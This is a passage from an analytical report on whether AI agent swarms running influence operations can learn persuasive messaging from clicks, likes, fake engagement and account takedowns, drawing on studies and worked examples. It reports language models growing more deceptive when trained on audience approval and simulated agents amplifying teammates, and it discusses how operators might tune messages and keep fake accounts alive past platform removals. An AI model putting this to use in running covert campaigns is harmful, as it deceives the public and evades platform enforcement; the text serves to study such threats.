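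The usual remedy, called shrinkage, is to pull each estimate towards the average, and to pull harder when the test was small. Both van Zwet and colleagues and *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) recommend it. An agent with thousands of past tests can do this well because it can work out how much versions usually differ. In the example of the 20 posts, it would correctly infer that most of the winner's lead was luck, which would make its estimate more accurate but wouldn't improve the post.

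Even a message that really does outperform the alternatives may lose its advantage. Robertson and colleagues found that Upworthy's click rates fell over time, and suggest that its headlines worked best while the style was new. Other publishers copied the style, and in 2016 Facebook changed its rankings to make such headlines less visible. A swarm that spread its winning messages across thousands of accounts at machine speed would probably make them lose their effect sooner.

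## How well do clicks, likes and shares track real influence?

A well-run A/B test can show which of two posts gets more clicks, but not whether that post also changes more minds. A swarm that tests thousands of posts this way will gradually find persuasive ones only if posts that get more clicks also tend to be more persuasive. Otherwise, it will just get better at attracting clicks.

### What makes a proxy useful

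An agent choosing between messages needs a proxy that ranks them in the same order as the outcome it stands in for. A proxy can predict votes well without showing which message changed them.

Clicks can be correlated with votes across people without showing which advert changes more votes. Suppose a campaign shows two adverts against a bus tax to 10,000 people each. A joke about the mayor gets 500 clicks, nearly all from people who already oppose the tax, and changes no votes. A plain list of fare increases gets 100 clicks and wins over 50 voters. In both audiences, people who clicked are more likely to vote against the tax than people who didn't, but an agent that compared the adverts by clicks would choose the joke.

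Views are even weaker evidence of a changed vote. Langlois-Berthelot and Janin (2026), in *Maps Without Destinations?*, point out that someone may see a message without taking it in, take it in without believing it, or believe it without acting on it. They would count a message as influential only if it made people behave differently from how they otherwise would have. That is stricter than some operators need, since those running a campaign against the courts may only want people to trust judges less.

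A proxy can be informative without causing the outcome. *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (2023) simulated advertising campaigns in which clicking had no effect on whether people bought anything. A model given data on clicks, and on purchases that followed them, still explained about 25% of the variation in the adverts' true effects, compared with about 20% without that data. The clicks helped because they reflected what kind of people had seen each advert. But the model was trained on campaigns whose true effects were known, and influence operations rarely have such a record.

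### Surrogate outcomes

Medical researchers have a formal condition for when an early measurement, called a surrogate outcome, can replace the result they care about. A trial of a blood pressure drug might take ten years to show whether the drug prevents strokes, so researchers may use blood pressure as the surrogate. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) credits the standard condition to Prentice, who published it in 1989. Once a doctor knows a patient's blood pressure and background, learning whether the patient took the drug must not change the doctor's estimate of their stroke risk. A drug that lowered blood pressure but also made blood clot more easily would fail this condition, because patients who took it would have more strokes than their blood pressure suggested.

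The economists Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang extended the idea by combining many early measurements into a single prediction, called a surrogate index. Researchers first take past records that contain both the early measurements and the final outcome, and work out how the measurements predict the outcome. They then run a new experiment, record only the early measurements, and compare the outcomes predicted for each group. The method needs three assumptions:

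- The groups in the new experiment are comparable, which random assignment normally ensures.
- The early measurements together meet Prentice's condition, so the treatment affects the final outcome only in ways they capture.
- The early measurements predict the final outcome in the same way in the new experiment as in the past records.

The method can work well in business. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared an index with the revenue customers brought in over 18 months. After the first month, the index gave estimates of the effect indistinguishable from those based on the real revenue. A policy that aimed directly at revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat what the company was already doing, so even revenue was a poor guide to later revenue until the researchers modelled the link between them.

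*Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, describes a cruder shortcut in which a company multiplies the short-run effect on one metric by a conversion factor. An agent that counted every 100 likes as one changed mind would be doing the same with an invented factor.

For a political message, the second assumption is the most doubtful, because a message can persuade people who never click on it. Past records can also make clicks look more powerful than they are, because a hidden trait, such as caring about buses, may lead people both to click more and to vote more. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), hidden causes like this lead to overestimates. Hidden causes can even produce a "surrogate paradox", in which a change to a service raises short-term engagement but drives users away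 in the long run.

An influence operation usually can't build an index that predicts changed votes from likes, because no past records link the two. A fraud network that logs both its conversations and its payments has the records it needs to build an index that predicts payments.

### What a weak proxy is worth

An agent with no index may still have a proxy that is slightly better than nothing, and it can partly compensate for the proxy's weakness by testing many messages. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 versions of a message. Their true effects and click rates each follow a bell curve, and the correlation between the two is 0.2, which is weak on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. If the agent compared two versions at random, the one with more clicks would be more persuasive about 56% of the time.

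The best of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. An agent that could measure persuasion perfectly would therefore gain 3.24 standard deviations of true effect by picking the best version. If it picks by clicks, the winner's click rate is 3.24 standard deviations above average, but only a fifth of that lead carries over to the true effect:

expected gain = correlation × expected lead of the winner = 0.2 × 3.24 ≈ 0.65

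The table gives the expected gain for other numbers of versions, in standard deviations of true effect.

| Versions compared | Perfect measure | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 0.65 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.43 | 0.97 |

A gain of 0.65 is worthwhile if the extra versions take almost no resources to produce, but better measurement helps far more than adding versions. An agent with a perfect measure would gain more by choosing among three versions than an agent with the weak proxy would by choosing among 1,000.

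The calculation also assumes that the agent knows each version's click rate exactly. If half the variation in the observed rates were luck, the correlation would fall from 0.2 to 0.14 and the gain from 0.65 to 0.46.

A more serious problem is that clicks may not track persuasion among the most extreme messages, which are the ones the agent selects. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. Suppose ten of the 1,000 versions are so outrageous that their click rates average four standard deviations above the rest, while their true effect averages one standard deviation below. The correlation across all 1,000 versions would fall only from 0.2 to about 0.15, so clicks would look almost as reliable as before. But one of the ten would nearly always get the most clicks, so the agent would typically choose a message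 about one standard deviation less persuasive than the rest, when it expected one 0.65 standard deviations more persuasive.

A small test could easily miss this danger. If an agent checked the proxy on 50 randomly chosen versions, there would be about a 60% chance that the sample included none of the ten.

### Do clicks lead to purchases?

The best evidence on how well clicks track a true outcome comes from online shops, which can measure both. In *Clicks Versus Conversion*, Weiss, Rosenbach and Eggenberger (2025) describe an A/B test at Digitec Galaxus, the online retailer they work for. They trained one version of its recommendation system to predict clicks and another to predict purchases. The purchase version increased the value of sales more than five times as much as the click version did.

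In the bell-curve example, choosing by clicks captures a fraction of the possible gain equal to the correlation, so a gain of less than a fifth is roughly what a correlation below 0.2 would produce. The comparison is loose because training a recommendation system differs from picking the best of many messages, and the size of the gap varies by shop.

How a seller attracts a click also affects what the shopper does next. *Contextual Visual Distinctiveness in Online Product Search* (2026) studied products that stood out visually from others on the same page of search results. On average, 11.6% of clicks led shoppers to put the product in their basket or buy it. Clicks attracted by this visual contrast did so about 7% less often. The extra clicks may have come from people who would otherwise have scrolled past, or some shoppers may have been merely curious.

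That loss is small, but everyone in the study was already searching an online shop, where a person who clicks on a kettle may well want one. People may click on a joke about the mayor without having any opinion about the bus tax.

### How much do messages differ in persuasiveness?

The proxy an agent uses to choose between political messages matters only if some messages are more persuasive than others. The largest public evidence on this comes from campaigns' own tests. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that 51 left-leaning US campaigns ran with Swayable, a company that tests adverts. More than 500,000 people watched either one of 617 political adverts or an unrelated public service video, then answered questions about how they would vote. The researchers had every experiment of this kind that Swayable had run,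 so campaigns could not withhold unfavourable results.

| Elections | Average effect on vote choice (points) | Standard deviation of true effects (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, mostly for Congress and state offices | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 2020, below president | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020, president | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The 1.4 in the first row comes from *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, which corrects the 1.5 in the article's text. The standard deviation of the adverts' effects was about half the average effect, so an advert one standard deviation above average was about 50% more persuasive than average. At that ratio, the weak proxy's gain of 0.65 standard deviations would make the chosen advert about a third more persuasive than average. The gain would probably be smaller for AI-written versions of a single message, because they would probably differ less than adverts from separate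 campaigns.

People are bad at predicting which messages will be more persuasive. *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) tested campaign professionals' intuitions about persuasion. Professionals and members of the public tried to predict the effects of 172 messages on 21 political issues, and the professionals did no better, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024). Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin* reports that neither group did much better than chance.

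General rules about what makes an advert work don't help much either. Hewitt and colleagues checked whether features such as a positive tone, an appeal to anger or the use of facts predicted which adverts worked. Features that predicted success in 2018 often failed to do so in 2020. Only one result held up across elections. Adverts that research assistants had rated as "pushy" did more to improve opinions of the candidate in both sets of 2020 races, but they had no consistent link with vote choice.

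This strengthens the case for using a weak proxy. An operator who can't run surveys would otherwise be choosing almost at random, and even a slight link between clicks and persuasion would improve on that. It also means an agent can't learn the link once and rely on it for years, because what persuades people changes from one election to the next.

### Does engagement identify the persuasive messages?

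Few studies have compared engagement directly with measured persuasion. No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to rank a large set of political messages by both.

The clearest older comparison is an undated test by Swayable and Harmony Labs, a media research group. Coffman's *Putting Metrics to the Test* reports that they promoted 18 videos on progressive issues on Facebook and recorded clicks, likes, shares and time spent. Separately, they showed the videos to randomly chosen groups in a survey of 10,000 people and measured whether each video changed opinions. They found no correlation between engagement and opinion change, and concluded that engagement is not a workable proxy for persuasion.

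The test was too small to support such a firm conclusion. With 18 videos, an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.47 to 0.47. If the true correlation were 0.2, a test of this size would have about a 12% chance of detecting it. Swayable's *Viral Political Ads May Not Be As Persuasive As You Think* describes a plot of dozens of combinations of videos and audiences, but they all use the same 18 videos.

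The persuasion scores were also noisy. Splitting 10,000 people evenly would put about 530 in each group. If the videos varied as much as the 2018 adverts in Hewitt and colleagues' archive, chance would account for about 70% of the variation in their scores. Even if engagement tracked true persuasion perfectly, the measured correlation would then typically be only about 0.54. Swayable also sells this kind of persuasion test, so it had a commercial interest in showing that engagement figures were worse. The result is good evidence against a very strong link, but there could still be a weak one that an agent could exploit.

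Recent studies often measure only engagement. *Multi-element Persuasion in Social Media Health Communication* (2026) studied which combinations of persuasive elements drew the most likes, comments and shares, and acknowledged that these counts don't directly measure changes in attitudes or behaviour.

Engagement can also rise when the message stays the same. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* showed some Facebook users posts without comments and others the same posts with supportive comments, opposing comments or one of each. Showing comments raised engagement by 13%, from a base of about 0.5%, and the effect was largest in conservative areas. The researchers measured beliefs in a separate survey experiment because engagement captured only part of the comments' possible effects. An AI agent that didn't know about the comments might attribute the rise in engagement to the post's wording.

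For some political adverts, however, a click is close to the outcome the campaign wants. Barrett and McGregor (2025), in *No Better Than Soup?*, distinguish adverts meant to persuade from those meant to raise money or collect email addresses. A campaign that wants sign-ups can reasonably judge an advert by how many people click through and sign up, but that figure is not evidence that the advert changed opinions.

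Survey answers are themselves a proxy for votes. Hewitt and colleagues estimate that an advert's effect in a survey is about 100 times its effect in a real campaign, where people pay less attention and the effect has time to fade. Campaigns that test adverts this way assume that all effects shrink by the same proportion, so the best advert in the survey is still the best on election day. The researchers know of no test of that assumption. It could be wrong if some adverts make a strong first impression and others have effects that last longer. So even if engagement tracked survey results, it might not track votes.

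Hewitt and colleagues reanalysed studies that had tested the same policy adverts twice, six months apart, and found that the adverts that did better the first time tended to do better again. They also cite research in which the messages that did best in surveys usually also changed behaviour the most.

### A post can't persuade people who never see it

Engagement is useful because, unlike a measure of persuasion per person, it is connected with reach. A campaign's total effect is the number of people who see the message multiplied by the average effect on each. Suppose a viral post gets 2 million viewers and changes the mind of one in 10,000, while a careful argument gets 20,000 viewers and changes the mind of one in 500. The post persuades 200 people and the argument only 40, although the argument is 20 times as persuasive per viewer.

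Where a platform shows popular posts to more people, choosing posts for engagement can increase total influence even if it slightly reduces persuasion per person. Wider reach doesn't help if the effect per person is zero, and it makes the damage worse if a post puts people off. Langlois-Berthelot and Janin add that more messages can cause overload or rejection, and that a message few people see can matter if it reaches people who are already close to acting.

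A malaria campaign in India shows why it also matters who sees a message. In *Can Facebook Ads Prevent Malaria?*, Donati, Rao and colleagues (2026) randomly chose which districts would receive adverts encouraging people to sleep under mosquito nets and seek treatment promptly. Across 8,253 survey responses, average effects on behaviour and reported malaria were small and not statistically significant, and health records showed no detectable overall effect.

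The campaign seemed to work for some people. In urban areas, recorded malaria fell by 33%, or 6.2 cases per million people a month, and better-off households used bed nets more. Poorer and rural households, who face more malaria, showed no significant change. The researchers looked for these differences after the main analysis, so they are less certain than a planned result.

According to Columbia Business School's *Why Social Media Engagement Doesn't Always Measure Success*, the platform had automatically directed the adverts to people likely to engage with them. They tended to have better internet connections and more time online, and were already at lower risk. Reaching a poorer or rural person cost almost twice as much. In a second experiment, with 1,542 people, the researchers made delivery more even. The adverts then increased the use of bed nets, with no detectable difference between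 richer and poorer people.

The message could therefore persuade the people at highest risk, but selecting viewers by engagement had probably kept it from reaching many of them. An agent that judged the campaign by engagement would not have noticed the problem. A political operator trying to reach undecided voters could make the same mistake, because the people most eager to engage with political posts may already have chosen a side.

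### What happens when models train on these signals?

An agent can use engagement to train the model that writes its messages, as well as to choose between finished ones. Meta has done this training for ordinary advertising. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a model that suggests new wordings for advertisers' text. The researchers, all current or former Meta employees, took pairs of past adverts that differed only in their text and used the click rates to train a second model to score adverts. They then trained AdLlama to write text that scored highly.

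In early 2024, a randomised trial gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or an earlier model trained to imitate good adverts. Over ten weeks, advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click rate (roughly 3.3% compared with 3.1%). The 95% confidence interval for the increase ran from about 0.7% to 13%. Some of the gain may have come from the number of adverts, because these advertisers also created 18.5% more versions of their text, which gave Facebook's delivery system more to choose from.

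The experiment shows that training on clicks can produce more clicks from real people. The researchers acknowledge that the true goal is usually purchases, but the main results don't include them. They used clicks because purchases are rare, which makes them a much noisier signal. They call the higher click rate a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but that follows only if the extra clicks led to sales about as often as the others.

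Several features of AdLlama limited how far it could exploit its proxy. Its training penalised text that differed too much from the original model's, as well as overlong text, which the model had tended to write. It was trained in a single round on past data, so it was never trained on clicks on its own adverts. Advertisers also had to approve each version of an advert before it ran. An autonomous agent that kept retraining on its own results would have fewer of these checks.

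*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) examined what else changes when models train on an audience's approval. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts about real products, candidates and news stories. Another language model played 20 simulated people, who each chose between two messages for each item and explained their choice. The writing models then trained on the winning messages and, in one version, on the explanations too. A further model checked the resulting messages for false or misleading claims.

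The table gives the results for the version that used explanations. An untrained model would win 50% of choices against itself.

| Task | Model | Choices won against the untrained model | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
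| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Some models invented small details. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing, where the news article had given at least 78.

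The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's result in the fifth row. Llama's disinformation fell by 29% on the same task while its posts became more popular, so more approval doesn't always require more deception. The abstract also pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3% rise in election disinformation, although the two figures come from different models.

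The pattern was weaker when El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and other demographic details rather than by short biographies. Misleading sales claims still rose by 18% on average and populist language by 19%, but election disinformation didn't change on average. The effect of training a model to win an audience's approval therefore depends partly on who is in the audience.

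El and Zou tested only the product descriptions on real people. Participants preferred the trained Llama model's descriptions in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. But they only said which description would make them more likely to buy, and didn't actually buy anything. Only a language model judged the election messages and social media posts, so the gains in "votes" and "engagement" are gains in its approval.

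That model may have favoured the trained messages partly because they matched its own style. It was also unlikely to detect an invented death toll. El and Zou note, however, that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications. Training on real people might therefore produce less deception, or falsehoods that are harder to check.

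## What happens to the signal when the engagement is fake?

An agent that uses likes to choose or train its messages treats each like as coming from a person who saw the message. On real platforms, many likes come from fake, paid or automated accounts. A bot's like is no evidence of persuasion, and even a real person's like is only weak evidence. This is a particular problem for influence operations, which create a lot of fake engagement themselves.

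### Where fake engagement comes from

Suppose the mining company's contractor gives an AI agent control of the accounts of his 200 invented townspeople. The agent posts a message against the water rule and counts the likes the next day. Some of the likes come from real residents.

Some fake engagement may come from the operation's own accounts. The agent can subtract it exactly only if it has a full record of what every account did, and teams working for the same client may not share records. One of the Chinese campaigns that OpenAI exposed in June 2026 posted cartoons and comments on X about US tariffs. A separate set of fake accounts, which falsely complained that ChatGPT had leaked their data, repeatedly amplified those posts. OpenAI concluded that both sets probably belonged to the same network. An agent writing the tariff posts could have mistaken that attention for public interest.

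The contractor may also have bought likes. He knows how many he ordered, but not how many arrived or how many the platform later removed.

Other campaigns may share the post for their own reasons, and the operator has no record of what they did. Accounts from both sets in the Chinese network once quoted the same post by an unrelated, verified user within a few hours. OpenAI checked every account that had quoted it, and all of them appeared to be fake.

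Finally, bots unconnected to the water rule may react to the post. In July 2026, X removed 42,000 chatbot accounts in a crackdown on automated replies, according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026).

Platforms publish figures on fake accounts, but these don't show how many of the likes on any one post are fake. Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026) estimates that fake accounts made up about 4% of Facebook's daily active people in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth. One post might attract no bots and another hundreds without changing that average. Removal totals are even less informative. Bitdefender, a security company, points out that X removed close to three times as many accounts in a year as it had monthly users, so the total must include many that were active only briefly or not at all.

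### How fake likes can change the winner

Suppose the agent tests two versions of a message. Version A gets 1,000 real likes and 200 fake ones, and version B gets 800 real likes and 600 fake ones. B wins 1,400 to 1,200, although real people preferred A.

| Source of likes | Version A | Version B | Can the operator subtract them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1,000 | 800 | – |
| Own accounts | 50 | 300 | Yes, with complete records |
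| Bought likes | 50 | 100 | Roughly |
| Other campaigns | 40 | 50 | No |
| Unrelated bots | 60 | 150 | No |
| Total | 1,200 | 1,400 | |

The gap in likes that the agent sees is the gap among real people plus the gap in fake likes. A is 200 likes ahead among real people but 400 behind in fake likes, so it appears to be 200 behind.

If the agent subtracts its own accounts' likes, A correctly comes out ahead, by 1,150 to 1,100, though this lead is only a quarter of its true size. But suppose the sources of B's fake likes were reversed, with 300 from unrelated bots and 150 from the operation's own accounts. Subtracting the agent's own likes would then leave B ahead by 1,250 to 1,150, and B would stay ahead even if the agent also subtracted the bought likes.

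Fake likes do little harm to a comparison if both versions get the same number. If A has 1,000 real likes and B has 800, adding 400 fake likes to each leaves A ahead by 1,400 to 1,200, and the agent would only underestimate A's percentage lead. But bots may arrive in bursts, so the numbers might be equal only on average. If each version gets 400 fake likes on average, with a standard deviation of 200, A will come out ahead in about 76% of tests. Repeating the test reduces this noise, and averaging 16 such tests would put A ahead more than 99% of the time.

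Repeating the test doesn't remove the bias that arises when one version consistently attracts more fake likes than the other. For example, bots that look for posts about money might like a message about water bills and ignore one about jobs.

### What fake engagement costs and how much of it arrives

The 400 extra fake likes that put B ahead would cost about $4 to $10 at the prices in Surfshark's *Fake engagement* (2026). Surfshark, an online security company, collected these list prices from two sellers in August 2026.

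| Type of engagement | Price per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Views | $1.40 (TikTok) to $6.70 (YouTube) |
| Likes | About $10 to $25 |
| Followers | $14 to $20 on four platforms, $78 on YouTube |
| Shares | $17 to $68 |
| Comments | $93 to $287 |

Surfshark suggests that comment counts are a better sign of authentic interest than view counts, because comments are more expensive to fake. This makes sense if a campaign buys its comments, but an operation whose agents already write comments can add its own for almost nothing.

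Sellers of fake engagement are easy to find. In *Accountability Gaps in the Fake Follower Market*, Kalameyets, Owens and colleagues (2026) searched the web as users in 24 countries would and found more than 2,000 services selling fake social media activity. TikTok linked 27,217 accounts to one seller that was supporting a Romanian party and a far-right presidential candidate in 2024, according to *TikTok reports massive cheating in Romanian elections; multiple disinformation networks*.

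Buyers who know how much fake engagement they ordered still don't know how much to subtract from their totals. For *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) bought engagement in late 2025 for 126 harmless posts they had created on seven platforms. They work for a NATO-accredited research centre in Latvia that has run similar tests since 2019. They received about 99,000 comments, likes, shares and views from roughly 30,000 fake accounts. They put the cost at €252, though they give the same figure for a separate test on adverts.

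In the advert test, researchers ordered fake comments and counted them three days later. Instagram posts had on average 340% of the number ordered, X posts about 25% and YouTube posts 21%. Almost none appeared on Facebook, and none on TikTok.

Platforms also removed fake engagement from the ordinary posts at very different rates. After four weeks, 43% of it remained on X, 56% on YouTube, 79% on Facebook and all of it on Bluesky. If an operator bought 1,000 likes for a message on X and 1,000 for another on Bluesky, about 430 would remain on X after four weeks and all 1,000 on Bluesky. If he then subtracted 1,000 from each total, he would underestimate the real likes on X by about 570. Deleting an account doesn't always delete its likes. The Russian network VKontakte removed 96% of the fake accounts, but 70% of the fake engagement remained.

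Operators can also buy an account that already has an audience. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) found 25,404 social media accounts for sale on one marketplace, with a claimed total of 2.6 billion followers. Many of those followers may be real people who signed up for other content, such as football or cookery videos. An agent that took over such an account would get genuine likes from them.

Fake engagement may distort a political campaign's figures most just before an election, when the campaign most wants them to be accurate. To open a fake account, a seller usually has to receive a code by text message. University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of the prices of these verifications, which average $0.26 for a US account and $4.93 for a Japanese one. In the 30 days before national elections, prices rose by 12% for Telegram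 and 15% for WhatsApp, and the researchers suspect that influence operations drove up demand. They found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can easily post about another's election.

### How agents can end up learning from themselves

An operation's own agents may be the largest source of bias, because they tend to amplify whatever already looks popular. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, using a simulated social network modelled on X. Ten agents ran a campaign to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. Forty others played ordinary users, half sharing the campaign's views and half opposing them. All 50 ran on the same language model, Llama 3.3 70B.

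Each simulation lasted 50 rounds. In each round, an agent received feedback on its earlier posts, such as re-shares and comments, read a feed of other agents' posts and decided what to do. The researchers ran three settings three times each. In the first, the campaign agents knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they also met every five rounds to look at engagement figures and agree on a strategy.

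| What the campaign agents had | Share of their re-shares that went to teammates | Re-shares by ordinary agents, per campaign post | Comments by ordinary agents, per campaign post |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal only | 82% | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| The goal and teammates' names | 96% | 1.02 | 0.34 |
| The goal, teammates' names and strategy meetings | 94% | 1.19 | 0.33 |

Agents that knew who their teammates were often cited earlier engagement to justify their actions. One repeated a message because a similar one had already gained some support. Another wanted to re-share a post because "it has already gained engagement from several teammates". In the strategy meetings, agents repeatedly recommended boosting the posts that were doing best.

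Agents gave 82% of their re-shares to teammates even when they didn't know who their teammates were, although The Washington Times (2026) reported that they began amplifying one another once they knew. If they had picked posts at random, and every agent had posted equally often, the figure would have been about 18%. Agents looking for posts in favour of their candidate probably found mostly ones by their teammates. The setting in which agents don't know their teammates is the worst of the three for learning, because they would have to guess which accounts were real. An agent with a list of its teammates could at least subtract their re-shares.

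Fake engagement can create a feedback loop. An agent posts a slogan, and its teammates re-share it because it supports the campaign. The agent sees the share count rise and writes more posts like it. Its teammates then share the slogan further because it seems popular, so it can keep spreading even if no real person likes it.

Pólya's urn, a standard model in probability theory, shows how misleading such a loop can be. Suppose two slogans are equally good and each starts with one like. Every new like comes from a teammate, who picks a slogan with probability equal to its share of the likes so far. After 1,000 more likes, the leading slogan will have about 75% of the total on average, and chance alone determines which one leads. An agent that treated the likes as 1,000 separate opinions would see overwhelming evidence for the leader. Adding agents to the swarm would add more likes of the same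 kind.

Orlando and colleagues did not test whether their agents came to misjudge which messages worked. The campaign controlled a fifth of all accounts, far more than an operation could control on a large platform, so an unusually high share of the activity its agents saw came from their own side. An operation might control closer to a fifth of the accounts in a small town's Facebook group.

### Can fake engagement bring real influence?

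Ordinary agents re-shared campaign posts 59% more often when the campaign agents held strategy meetings than when they knew only their goal. Some of the campaign agents' activity may have helped the campaign, perhaps by putting its posts in front of more users. But the number of comments didn't change, and the audience didn't become more diverse.

The simulated feed took half its posts from accounts the agent followed and half at random. Real platforms promote popular posts more than that. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) examined the recommendation code that X published in 2023, which scores a post by a weighted sum of the likes, retweets, replies and quotes it is likely to get. Fake likes could therefore bring a post more real viewers if they raise its predicted engagement. *Authenticity Governance and the Market for Social Media Engagements* (Lindquist and Weltevrede,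 2024) links the growth of "engagement as a service" to the role of likes and follows in recommendations.

*CoSimRec* (Li, Shao and Lyu, 2026) simulated how much exposure fake activity can gain. Its main test had 200 simulated accounts and 1,000 items, 40 of which a coordinated group promoted. When the system ranked items by popularity, the group's activity raised the promoted items' share of ordinary users' recommendations by 47 percentage points in a test based on music data and by 14 points in one based on film data. When the system recommended items at random, the activity had almost no effect. A more sophisticated system was harder to influence, with fake profiles making essentially no difference at rates of up to 15% and adding about 3.5 points at 25%.

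Li and colleagues measured exposure, not persuasion, and did not model their users closely on real behaviour. Coordinated accounts may also be limited in how far they can draw in other people. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) found that links between coordinated and other accounts made up at most about half of the links in a retweet chain, however many coordinated accounts took part.

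If fake likes attract real viewers, subtracting the fake likes doesn't give a fair comparison of the two messages. Suppose the 600 fake likes on version B led the platform to show it to more people, and 300 of its 800 real likes came from those extra viewers. The 800 then overstates the appeal of B's wording, but it correctly includes the real likes that the fake ones brought in. Li and colleagues can separate the two effects because they rerun each simulation without the coordinated activity. An operator on a real platform can't do this, because they see only what happened with the fake likes in place.

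The other Chinese campaign in OpenAI's June report criticised US data centres. A work report on its Facebook activity proposed having its accounts interact with one another to spread messages while looking organic, and repeatedly testing topics, formats and audiences. Doing both would inflate the figures the operator used to choose messages. But most of the posts OpenAI found from the two campaigns drew little or no engagement.

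### Why platforms may tolerate inflated figures

Platforms could give everyone more accurate counts by removing more fake accounts, but they have a financial reason to hold back. Luca Luceri, one of the researchers behind the Southern California simulation, told The Washington Times that removing coordinated accounts could shrink a platform's active user base, which conflicts with its advertising business. Investors reacted badly when Twitter confirmed in July 2018 that it had suspended nearly 70 million accounts in two months. Its shares fell by almost 9%, cutting its market value by $3.1 billion (Shen, 2018, *Twitter Sheds $3.1 Billion After Suspending Millions of Questionable Accounts*).

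People with something real to offer may also buy fake followers. Huang and Liu (2025) modelled a market in which influencers try to attract advertisers. In some conditions, poor influencers buy fake followers to look like good ones. In others, good influencers buy them to stay ahead of imitators, and the inflated follower counts still rank the influencers correctly.

Platforms still remove fake accounts despite the financial incentive not to. On average, they removed 50% of the fake accounts that Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues identified in 2025, up from 13% the year before. According to Social Media Today, X said in April 2026 that it was suspending 208 bots a minute, which would come to about 300,000 a day. TikTok removed almost 148 million fake accounts in the last quarter of 2025, according to Arab News' *TikTok reinforces commitment to a safer digital space in MENA* (2026).

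Purges of fake engagement make like counts more accurate, but often too late for an agent that needs quick results. In the 2025 experiment, about three-quarters of the fake engagement arrived within three days, and much of it was still online four weeks later. An agent that chose its winning message on the third day would have to recount later to discover that some of the likes had disappeared.

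## Are account takedowns a clearer signal than persuasion?

The purges that make like counts more accurate also show an operator which of his accounts the platform has removed. He can check this in seconds, but he may never find out whether a fake townsperson changed a neighbour's mind. An AI agent could therefore learn to keep accounts online long before it learned to persuade anyone.

| Property | Strength of a takedown as a signal | Weakness |
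|---|---|---|
| Validity | Settles whether the account still exists | Doesn't measure influence |
| Noise | The account is either up or gone | Luck still affects which accounts go |
| Delay | Sometimes hours or less | Sometimes months, and an account that is up today may go tomorrow |
| Attribution | Applies to one known account | The platform may not give its reason |
| Cost of observing | Almost nothing to check | Each bad result costs an account |
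| Exposure to manipulation | Bots can't inflate it as they inflate likes | Opponents can file false reports |

The delay depends heavily on the platform. Doppelganger, a Russian operation known for its fake copies of news websites, keeps trying to run adverts on Facebook. According to Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), automated systems usually block these adverts before anyone sees them. X has sometimes been much slower. In November 2023, Meta publicly named X accounts that belonged to covert networks. By mid-February 2024, X had removed only one account from the Russian network, according to the Stanford Freeman Spogli Institute's *How Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior continues on Social Platforms*. An agent running those accounts might have attributed their survival to its own skill, when in fact X had not acted.

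### Why survival takes fewer observations

Suppose the mining company's contractor splits his 200 invented townspeople at random into two groups of 100, and an AI agent runs each group in a different way. After a month, 60 accounts in one group and 40 in the other are still up. The average survival rate is 50%, so the variance is 0.25, and the difference is 0.2. By the same rule of thumb as for A/B tests, the number of accounts needed in each group is

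16 × 0.25 / 0.2² = 100

The contractor has just enough accounts to detect a gap this large. But he would need 160,000 survey answers for each of two messages to detect a half-point difference in support between them.

This advantage comes entirely from the size of the gap. Whether an account is up or gone is just as noisy a measure as a yes-or-no survey answer. A 20-point gap is 40 times as large as a half-point gap, and the required sample shrinks with the square of the difference, so the contractor needs only 1/1,600 as many observations. If survival differed by only half a point between the two ways of running accounts, he would need 160,000 accounts in each group too.

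Removal rates could plausibly differ by 20 percentage points between platforms. In the NATO-accredited centre's 2025 experiment, VKontakte's removal rate for fake accounts was 46 points above the average. An agent could learn fairly quickly which platforms remove most of its accounts. It would probably learn much less by comparing takedowns for two slogans, because Meta removes covert networks based on how the accounts behave, not what they post.

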